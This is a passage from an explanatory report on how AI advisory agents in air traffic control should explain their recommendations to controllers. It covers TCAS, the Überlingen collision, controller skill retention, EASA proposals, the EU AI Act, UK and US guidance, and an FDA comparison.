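The wording of the second layer shows how hard it is to be both brief and informative. When two aircraft swap places, the text gives the new order and each one's expected time on the runway. A controller can read this in a few seconds, but she has to open the third layer to find the cause, such as an arrival that has changed speed or a departure that has just started its engines.

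The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study had similar ideas. One suggested a "Why?" button that would open a short text or highlight the relevant traffic. Another said keywords would be enough and the English need not be perfect. One wanted any explanation to appear at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. For reviews after the shift, the controllers preferred more detail, with pictures or a radar playback, because a bare instruction to turn left means little once the traffic has gone.

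For "S, climb to 360", the top layer could show the clearance, highlight A and B, and give the latest time to act. The controller could click to see why A can't descend and how the climb compares with turning S, and leave the full record until after the shift. If the controller spends ten seconds on each of 40 recommendations an hour, and an extra minute on one in ten, the total is just under 11 minutes an hour.

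The list of relevant aircraft belongs in the top layer. People tend to ask for more when they feel unsure, as the students in the vehicle experiments did, but a controller who has forgotten about E does not feel unsure and so may not ask. Comparisons of fuel and delay can go lower down, since missing them is unlikely to cause an accident.

Venditti and colleagues suggest that a later system could estimate the controller's mental load and choose how much detail to show her. She would then need to know what the system had left out. Kirwan (2025) also points out in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that people may find it intrusive if a system monitors their behaviour and physical reactions.

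### Instructions without reasons

In the cockpit, some decisions leave no time for even a ten-second explanation. The short-term conflict alert warns the controller, while pilots have the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes as an airborne system based on transponders. TCAS usually alerts the crew to nearby traffic first. If a collision threatens, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, without giving a reason, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

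International Civil Aviation Organization rules require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if the controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. TCAS calculates its instructions on the assumption that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if it later strengthens or reverses an instruction. Once a crew reports that they are following TCAS, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

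The rule became this firm after a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at flight level 360. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The international rules of the time were ambiguous about which instruction took priority, and in 2003 the organisation clarified that the TCAS instruction did.

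Either a climb or a descent would have taken the Tupolev clear of a level aircraft, but the Boeing was descending, and the controller did not know that TCAS had told its crew to do so. A message that the Boeing was descending might have helped the Tupolev's crew, but they would have had to read it and weigh it against the controller's order within seconds, which a firm rule makes unnecessary.

### When should an operator simply obey?

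Pilots have little to gain from judging a TCAS instruction. Checking it would take time they need for the manoeuvre, they rarely have better information about the other aircraft, and each crew's safety depends on the other crew following TCAS. Engineers and regulators test the system beforehand, and pilots practise responding to it in simulators. TCAS does one narrow job, so it can be tested much more thoroughly than an agent that advises on a whole sector. The TAPAS conclusion that explanation belongs in training and certification fits TCAS better than it fits an advisory agent.

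The controller has a couple of minutes to decide on the climb for S, and the other crews are not relying on S to climb at once. She may know about an agreement with the next sector, or a report of turbulence at flight level 360, that is missing from the agent's data.

Late recommendations fall between these cases. Suppose the agent first recommends the climb 2 minutes and 40 seconds before S would lose separation. On the earlier figures, the controller has ten seconds to decide. She can't check the advice properly in that time, and nobody has tested the agent to the standard that would justify following it without checking. If the system requires her approval anyway, she becomes responsible for a decision she had too little time to consider.

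A provider could avoid this by setting a deadline for each kind of recommendation. After the deadline, the display would remove the recommendation and the controller would use a remedy she has practised. This would sometimes discard good advice, but it would also press developers to make the agent recommend earlier, when the advice and the explanation are more useful.

IFATCA argues that controllers cannot reasonably bear full responsibility for errors from opaque automation, because they have no influence over its design or testing. The federation represents controllers, so it has an interest in the matter, but its argument is persuasive when the controller has only ten seconds.

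### Learning where a tool can be trusted

Air traffic controllers learn which outputs from their present tools need a second look, rather than accepting or checking everything. In their 2025 study of UK operations rooms, Procter and Rouncefield describe this as knowing a tool's "trust contours", or where it deserves more or less trust. One controller told them that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts. Another estimated that 90% of a tool's output was "spot on", and took extra care in situations where it had misled them before.

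Procter and Rouncefield (2026) explain in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that controllers draw on several sources for this knowledge. They remember awkward cases, compare one tool with another, and use what they know about how a tool works. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. Members of a watch, the group that works the same shifts, share tips, and different watches use the same equipment somewhat differently.

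An explanation can speed up this learning. Controllers could conclude from the TomJet case alone that Hawk overreacts to slow catch-ups. Time spent on an explanation in a quiet period can save time later, because the controller knows which recommendations to check carefully.

Controllers will probably find it harder to learn when to trust an AI agent than when to trust a conflict alert, because they rarely find out whether advice they declined was right. Agents also change, so a controller who had learned the weaknesses of Hawk's January 2025 version would have been partly wrong about the August one. After each significant update, she would need to know which of her habits no longer apply.

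Simulator training can supply the feedback that real traffic doesn't. An instructor can include a recommendation that doesn't account for E, see whether the trainee catches the error, and then run the climb to show the result. If the trainee declines a good climb, the instructor can run that too. Wrong advice should be much more common in these exercises than in service, as it is in experiments.

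*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes that an instructor could use Agent Mallard's replay display in the review afterwards, to examine how the agent dealt with a series of knock-on conflicts and whether an expert would have chosen the same strategies.

Controller training already relies heavily on explanation. The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study described instructors who pause the simulator, point at the radar and talk through what went wrong, or go over a recording after the session. Some trainees hold back questions for fear of looking foolish, and they might feel freer to open an agent's explanation in private. However, an instructor can watch a trainee's reaction and try another explanation, which a fixed display cannot do.

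Trainees also need to be told about the agent's weaknesses. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust. Suppliers therefore have less reason to fear that disclosing weaknesses will discourage controllers from using the agent.

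IFATCA (2025) wants training programmes to prepare controllers for work alongside AI. Kirwan reports that pilots and controllers who tried three prototype assistants in simulations also said they would want specialised training. But he warns against using training to make up for a badly designed system. He thinks no amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow how a complex AI system reaches its advice, unless the system adds a layer of explanation.

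### Keeping the skill to judge

A controller can judge a recommendation only because she could have worked out a solution herself, and she keeps that skill by using it. Procter and Rouncefield cite warnings from Kirwan and from Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025) that controllers will lose skills if their role becomes purely supervisory. The second warning appears in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration published for people who design and buy its decision support tools.

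Controllers in the TAPAS simulations raised the same concern about the highest level of automation they tried, in which the system acted and they monitored it. When the researchers made the prototype malfunction, the controllers noticed in every run and took over successfully. But these were experienced controllers with fresh skills in a three-day exercise, so the result doesn't show whether people could still take over after years of monitoring.

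IFATCA criticises designs that automate routine work and hand rare, difficult situations back to the human. A controller who issues few clearances on ordinary days gets less practice for the day the automation fails, when she may be handling more aircraft than she would have accepted without it. The federation therefore wants controllers to stay actively involved, with clear fallback procedures and training for periods when the automation is unavailable or misleading.

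UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their validation, which allows them to work a particular sector. Procter and Rouncefield cite this requirement to stress the danger of a supervisory role. It would be a weak safeguard even under the advisory arrangement, because it counts hours worked, however few clearances the controller works out for herself. Suppose a controller issues 40 clearances an hour, or 560 in 14 hours. If an agent recommends all of them and she accepts 95% after a brief check, she meets the requirement while working out only about 28 for herself.

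To protect these skills, Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles, keeping up hands-on controlling, and training them in the agent's methods and limits. A provider could separately count the hours controllers work without the agent. It could also have the controller choose her own clearance before she sees the agent's, at least in light traffic. Choosing first takes longer, but it keeps her in practice and gives her something to compare the advice with.

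According to Kirwan, controllers who tried the Alicante assistant said they would probably use it when their workload was high, partly to avoid losing skills. This would preserve their practice in ordinary traffic, but they would mostly read the assistant's advice when they had least time to check it, and they would learn its weaknesses only under pressure. Practising with the assistant in some quiet periods would help with both problems, provided that controllers also work without it in others.

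## What do the rules require operators to be told?

The 14-hour rule protects a controller's practice, but as of early October 2026, no aviation rule in force in the European Union, the UK or the United States appears to require anyone to tell her how an AI system reached a recommendation or why it is a good one. Regulators have written a good deal about explanations, but mostly in guidance and proposals. The table gives the likely position in December 2026, with a US rule on medical software for contrast.

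| Text | Who has to act | What the operator should get | "How" or "why" | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Applicants for approval of an AI system | Explanations that let her judge whether the advice is appropriate | Both | No, it is guidance |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Organisations that seek approval | Explanations during operation and the means to oversee the system | Both, according to a summary | No, unless EASA adopts them by then |
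| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Help in interpreting outputs, and the power to disregard them | Either could do | No |
| UK and US aviation guidance on AI | Nobody is strictly bound | General principles of transparency and oversight | Not specified | No |
| US test for medical software | Developers who want to avoid regulation as a medical device | The basis of each recommendation | Both | Yes |

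### EASA's levels of AI

In its concept paper, EASA bases its expectations on how much the AI system leaves to the human.

| Level | What the system does | Explanation expected during operation |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** | Adds to the operator's information, for example by checking the intermediate levels of a climb | No more than present systems give |
| **1B** | Helps her decide, for example by proposing a route | Enough to support her decision |
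| **2A** | Decides or acts within a fixed division of tasks, under her oversight | Enough for her to cooperate with it |
| **2B** | Works jointly with her, and the two can change who does what | Enough for her to negotiate with it |
| **3A** | Works independently, but she can override it | Enough for her to override it |
| **3B** | Works alone | None, because there is no operator |

EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A, although an agent that recommends "S, climb to 360" and waits for the controller's consent seems to fit Level 1B, where the decision still requires human judgement. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* places its imagined advisory trial on the boundary between Levels 1 and 2.

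At Level 1B, EASA adds only its principles for explanations. At Level 2, it adds objectives for teamwork between human and machine, including how they share tasks and recover from errors. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's plans, the head of training at a Spanish flying school said that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. A supplier therefore has good reason to describe its agent as Level 1B. Even if that description was accurate at first, it could be misleading a year later if controllers had come to accept nearly all its recommendations after a glance.

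### What EASA wants an explanation to contain

Ten of the concept paper's objectives concern explanations for end users. The most important is that the person who receives an explanation can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content, which would look like this for the climb:

- **The goal:** S passes above A, with separation already ensured.
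- **The elements considered:** the agent took A and B into account.
- **The reasoning:** descending A would create a conflict with B. This can also include the weight given to each factor.
- **The trade-off:** the climb uses less fuel than moving B and then A, but takes one more clearance.
- **The data sources:** radar tracks, flight plans and a wind forecast.
- **The background:** the assumptions and context behind the agent's training.

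The goal corresponds to NIST's "why", the reasoning to its "how", and the trade-off partly to both. EASA gives the six items as examples of what an explanation might contain, so a supplier can leave out some of them if it can show that the operator doesn't need them.

The right level of detail depends on the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and her trust in the system. EASA suggests that a person who trusts the system may accept less detail. Trust does affect how much detail people will tolerate, but it is a poor guide to how much they need. If detail were reduced as trust grew, a controller who trusted an agent too much would see the least of the information that could show her mistake.

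EASA's advice on urgent situations is not entirely consistent. When discussing detail, EASA says operators in time-critical situations need concise explanations, but when discussing timing, it says they do not need an explanation in real time and would not benefit from one. It does not define "time-critical", so a supplier could apply either statement to a controller who has 2.3 minutes to decide on the climb. The first would call for a short list of aircraft and a reason, while the second would let the supplier leave both until after the shift.

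Training can fill some of the gap. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what an operator has already learned about a system and can use to work out why it acted as it did. She should also be able to ask for more detail when she needs it. Both approaches suit the climb if the agent recommends it early enough.

Other objectives require the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and the confidence level of its output. Operators should learn procedures for handling the warnings this monitoring produces, and should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. For example, an agent trained on ordinary traffic could warn the controller that a thunderstorm has pushed aircraft onto routes unlike any in its training data. A list of relevant aircraft would look normal in that case, even if the recommendation was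 unreliable.

One EASA objective comes close to requiring faithful explanations. Under it, the applicant should ensure the "validity" of the explanation for each relevant output. EASA suggests ways of meeting many of its objectives, but not this one. Suppose a neural network makes a recommendation, and a separate, ordinary conflict test produces the list of aircraft offered as the explanation. The supplier could argue that the list is valid because every aircraft on it is a potential problem. An assessor who takes validity to mean faithfulness would want to know whether those aircraft affected the network's recommendation.

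The concept paper is not binding by itself. EASA describes it as an early view of what applicants might have to show, and can refer to it in the documents for a particular certification project. A binding specification already requires cockpits to be designed to reduce and manage crew errors, but EASA found no equivalent for air traffic control. Regulation 2017/373, the main EU law on air traffic services, requires a provider to assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures and human roles together. A provider that introduced an advisory agent would therefore have to consider the effect on controllers, but the regulation does not specify what the agent must show them.

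### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The aim is to encourage systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable" (quoted in Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

The proposal contains detailed specifications, called DS.AI, that would apply across aviation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, lists explanations during operation and a shared picture of the situation among the requirements for human-centred design. It takes explainability to mean that a system can tell the operator why it made a recommendation. In its air traffic example, an assistant explains its solution to a conflict and lets the controller override it at once. The example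 is the website's own, so it does not show that the specifications require this much detail.

EASA told Halldale that explanations and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. It also confirmed that the framework initially limits how safety-critical an AI system may be and does not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. The ban on learning in service would help controllers, because the habits they form about an agent would stay valid until its next documented update.

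According to 120magl, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 but exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An agent that advises on separation could be covered or excluded. Its bad advice could contribute to a collision, but a controller has to accept it first, and TCAS offers a last defence. If a supplier relies on the controller's check to show that the agent's failure would not be catastrophic, the safety argument depends partly on what she can see of the agent's reasoning.

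The proposal may also not cover the agents that Project Bluebird has built. 120magl reports that the proposal focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples or finds patterns in unlabelled data. Of these agents, Hawk follows rules and Falcon searches for an efficient plan. Waller's presentation for EASA, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, puts expert systems and optimisation in a separate category from machine learning. Reinforcement learning is a third approach, and 120magl lists it among the challenges for later.

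EASA (2026) has begun to cover these techniques in guidance, with a proposed third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3. EASA published the draft on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. Because it is a draft of non-binding guidance, it is even further from being law than the proposed specifications.

The consultation on those specifications was due to close on 10 February 2026, but EASA's consultation list shows it stayed open until 10 March. No final decision appears to have been made public. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal.

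A second proposal, due in 2026, should connect the general specifications to existing aviation law. According to EASA's terms of reference, the regulations it may amend include those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences. This proposal matters more to controllers than the first, because a general specification for AI has little effect until another rule requires providers or suppliers to follow it. The second proposal had apparently not appeared by early October. The 2026 proposals on EASA's list in late July dealt with aerodromes and environmental protection, and the September paper does not mention a second one on AI. Even if EASA publishes it in 2026, consultation and adoption will continue well past December.

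### Does the EU AI Act reach the control room?

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes air traffic applications as likely to be high-risk, and 120magl lists aviation as a high-risk field. The text of the Act as adopted in 2024 supports a narrower conclusion.

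A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways, one of which is being used for a purpose listed in Annex III. That annex covers safety components in the management of road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but it does not mention air traffic.

The other way for a system to count as high-risk is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under a law listed in Annex I and needs an independent conformity assessment. The EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, is on the list, but only for unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely. This excludes an agent that advises a controller about airliners. The entry is also in Section B of the annex, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems under that section's laws from most of the Act, including the duties to inform operators.

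Article 108 applies the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation indirectly. It amends Regulation 2018/1139 so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. The amendment covers rules on air traffic management as well as aircraft. EASA says NPA 2025-07 responds to the Act's requirements and is meant to support AI in the aviation fields that Article 108 identifies.

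The Act's standards can therefore apply in the control room through aviation law, in whatever form EASA and the Commission adapt them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Aerospace Industry*, however, the Act excludes military systems unless they are also used for civilian purposes.

Two articles would shape what controllers learn. Article 13 obliges the supplier to make a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, here the air traffic control provider. The supplier must provide instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output. A supplier whose system explains nothing might therefore have little to describe on this point. It could also meet much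 of Article 13 with a manual that controllers never have in front of them.

Article 14 is closer to her work, because it concerns the people who oversee the system. The supplier must design it so that they can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
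- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it recommends
- interrupt it safely.

Neither article specifies whether operators must be told "how" or "why". A list of relevant aircraft, a plan or a sentence of reasons might each help someone interpret a recommendation. The duty about over-reliance is also modest. A warning in training could make a controller aware of the tendency, but in the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, even a display that exposed the errors did not lead people to decline significantly more wrong advice. A "reject" button lets her disregard the recommended climb, but she can do so safely only if she has time to find another solution.

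Article 108 covers Articles 8 to 15, but not Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This omission matters less than it would elsewhere, because aviation law already regulates controllers' training. But training on AI agents would have to be added to those rules, perhaps through the second EASA proposal.

The high-risk duties will not yet apply in December 2026. In July, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product laws in Annex I. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, which cover human oversight and complex or connected systems. Even after these dates, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to an agent like the one in the example unless the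 aviation rules change.

### UK and US aviation

Project Bluebird's agents would first work in the UK. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* finds no established route to approval there for an agent that learned by trial and error, but it identifies two relevant documents from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator. CAP 493, the manual of air traffic services, sets out controllers' responsibilities, separation standards and the clearances they may issue. CAP 2970 covers AI in aviation, including transparency, explainability and human oversight, but the paper describes this guidance as emerging and incomplete.

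CAP 493 is a manual for human controllers, but it would also influence the agent's explanations. In the imagined trial, the agent's recommendations must follow the manual's procedures, and the controller must be able to interpret its explanations in the manual's terms. "S passes above A at 360, and B blocks A's descent" meets that standard, but "Estimated future reward fell by 0.4" does not, although it might help an engineer.

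The CAA has gone further for equipment on aircraft. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework, with explainability as one of its four parts, and mentions the limits to human understanding of such systems. It does not cover air traffic control. Still, a supplier's preparation for EASA's objectives would probably be useful in the UK.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a strategy for establishing that AI is safe, but does not prescribe what a controller's display must contain. It warns against treating AI as if it were a person, since that could obscure the responsibility of the people who design and operate it. The FAA's human factors guidance by Smith, Roth and colleagues is more practical, but it does not bind designers or buyers.

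In the Bluebird case study, the controller stays responsible for every clearance, including those an agent recommends. Pilots might not know that an agent was involved. But these UK and US documents, as the case study describes them, give the controller no enforceable right to know why the agent recommended a clearance.

### Can the professional check the advice for herself?

US medical law has such a match, in the form of an incentive for developers. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so its developer does not have to satisfy the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

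1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

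A plausible reason is not enough to meet the last condition. In its guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software works, which data and studies it is based on, and how well it performed in tests. The professional should also be told which facts about the patient the software used, and whether any were missing or unexpected. This information covers both "how" and "why" so that she can reach her own conclusion.

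The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a medical device because it considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A tool that suggests whether to prescribe antibiotics to a patient who can safely wait might not count as a device. An alarm that calls for treatment within minutes would, however good its explanation. The developer can still sell the alarm, but has to satisfy the FDA's rules for devices first.

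The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency had been wary of software that offered one recommendation instead of several options, because professionals might simply follow it. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The FDA could not drop the independent-review test because it is in the statute.

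No such test exists for air traffic control. If one did, the agent that recommends the climb would probably fail it, because the agent works from a continuous stream of radar data, which resembles the signals in the first condition, and because the controller has only a couple of minutes. A regulator that followed the FDA's logic would then require strong evidence of the agent's performance before letting it advise anyone.

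When time is short, EASA accepts that the explanation may have to come later, while the FDA stops counting on the professional's review as a safeguard and examines the software more strictly. The FDA's approach is sounder on this point, because an explanation given after the shift comes too late to help anyone decline the advice.

### One list against each text

Suppose an air traffic control supplier displays only the clearance, "S, climb to 360", and a faithful list of the relevant aircraft, A and B. The list would help to meet the requirements of most of these texts but would not be enough to satisfy any of them. The rows for the AI Act assume that aviation rules have adopted its requirements, and the last row applies the medical test by analogy.

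| Text | What the list would contribute | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **EASA's concept paper** | The elements the agent considered, in a form she can read quickly | The goal and any trade-off she needs, further detail on request, evidence of validity, and warnings about unsafe conditions |
| **EASA's proposed specifications** | Part of the explanation and of the shared picture | The means to override the agent and manage errors, and a risk assessment |
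| **AI Act, Article 13** | Some help in interpreting an output | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | A chance to notice an anomaly, such as a missing aircraft | Training on limits and over-reliance, and a practical way to disregard or stop the agent |
| **UK guidance, as the case study describes it** | An explanation in a controller's own terms | Evidence for the regulator, and records of the agent's design and training |
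| **The FDA's test** | The facts about this case that the agent used | The method, the evidence behind it, its performance in tests, and enough time to review them |

EASA's concept paper supports the list most strongly, because it includes the elements a system considered among the possible contents of an explanation. It is also the only one of these texts that would clearly lead an assessor to ask whether the list is valid. Under Article 14, an assessor could object that a list including aircraft the agent ignored stops the controller from noticing a malfunction, but the article sets no explicit standard for the accuracy of explanations.

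The supplier can meet some of the remaining duties by adding missing information to the screen, such as the goal of the climb and the latest time to act. Accuracy figures and typical errors are better covered in training, since the controller cannot use a table of test results while S approaches A. Records of the agent's design are for the regulator. Putting all of this on the radar screen would give the controller a worse display than showing only A and B.

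Conversely, a supplier could write good instructions, provide a reject button and train controllers about over-reliance, but show no list. Depending on how EASA words the final rules, this might satisfy the parts that come from the AI Act, but the controller would still have no quick way to tell whether this climb was good.

### Is it fair to hold her responsible?

The case for leaving responsibility with the controller is strong because pilots need one source of instructions and somebody has to be in charge when the agent and the radar picture disagree. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It added that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track its inputs and processing. The two demands belong together, but controllers'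 present duties cover only the first.

Responsibility can mean a duty to take charge or liability to blame afterwards. A controller can reasonably have the first in every case. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done in the time available, and that differs between errors that would look identical in a log of accepted advice:

- Aircraft E is on her radar at flight level 360 but missing from the agent's list, and she has two minutes. She had the information and the time, so some of the responsibility is fairly hers, though the supplier still built an agent that overlooked E.
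- The list includes E, but the agent did not take it into account. The display gave her a false reason to think that somebody had already dealt with E, so the supplier bears more of the responsibility.
- The agent expects S to climb faster than it can, and does not display the expected time. A controller knows to be wary of a climb that works only if it is quick, but she could not see how much the agent was relying on it.
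- The advice arrives ten seconds before the deadline. She could not have checked it, and the organisation that asked for her approval anyway should answer for that arrangement.
- A data fault has removed E from both her screen and the agent's input. No explanation of the agent's reasoning would have helped her.

The controller remains answerable in the first case, where checking would have worked, so being able to blame the display in the last two should not make her check less carefully. Blaming her for those two would not make anyone more careful, because she could have done nothing more at the time. It might also encourage the supplier and the provider to leave the faults unfixed.

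EU law partly reflects this. Regulation 376/2014, on reporting aviation incidents, defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. Someone judging a controller who accepted a bad climb would therefore have to consider what her training had taught her about the agent. The definition does not mention what the agent had shown her, although that could matter as much.

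EASA wants operational data that can explain, after the event, how a system behaved and how it and the user interacted. For accident investigations, this may require recording what the controller did at her workstation, for instance with images. A log that contained only "recommended: climb; accepted" could make any of the five errors look like her mistake. The official investigations EASA has in mind aim to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, but employers and courts may have to decide who was to blame.

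Records can also pressure her to agree. If she declines the climb, turns S behind A and loses separation, the log will show that she refused the agent's remedy, whereas after accepting a bad climb she can at least say the agent recommended it. A controller who expects to be judged this way might accept advice she doubts, which defeats the purpose of making her responsible.

On the night of the Überlingen collision, technicians working on the radar system had switched off its visual conflict alert, and the controller did not know. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at his employer, Skyguide, of negligent homicide. The controller had died three years earlier, so the court never had to rule on his share of the responsibility.

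An advisory agent could produce the same situation less visibly, because it might keep making recommendations after losing some of its data. In its September paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. For the climb, an authority could ask the provider, before the agent entered service, how the controller would find out if the agent lost track of B.
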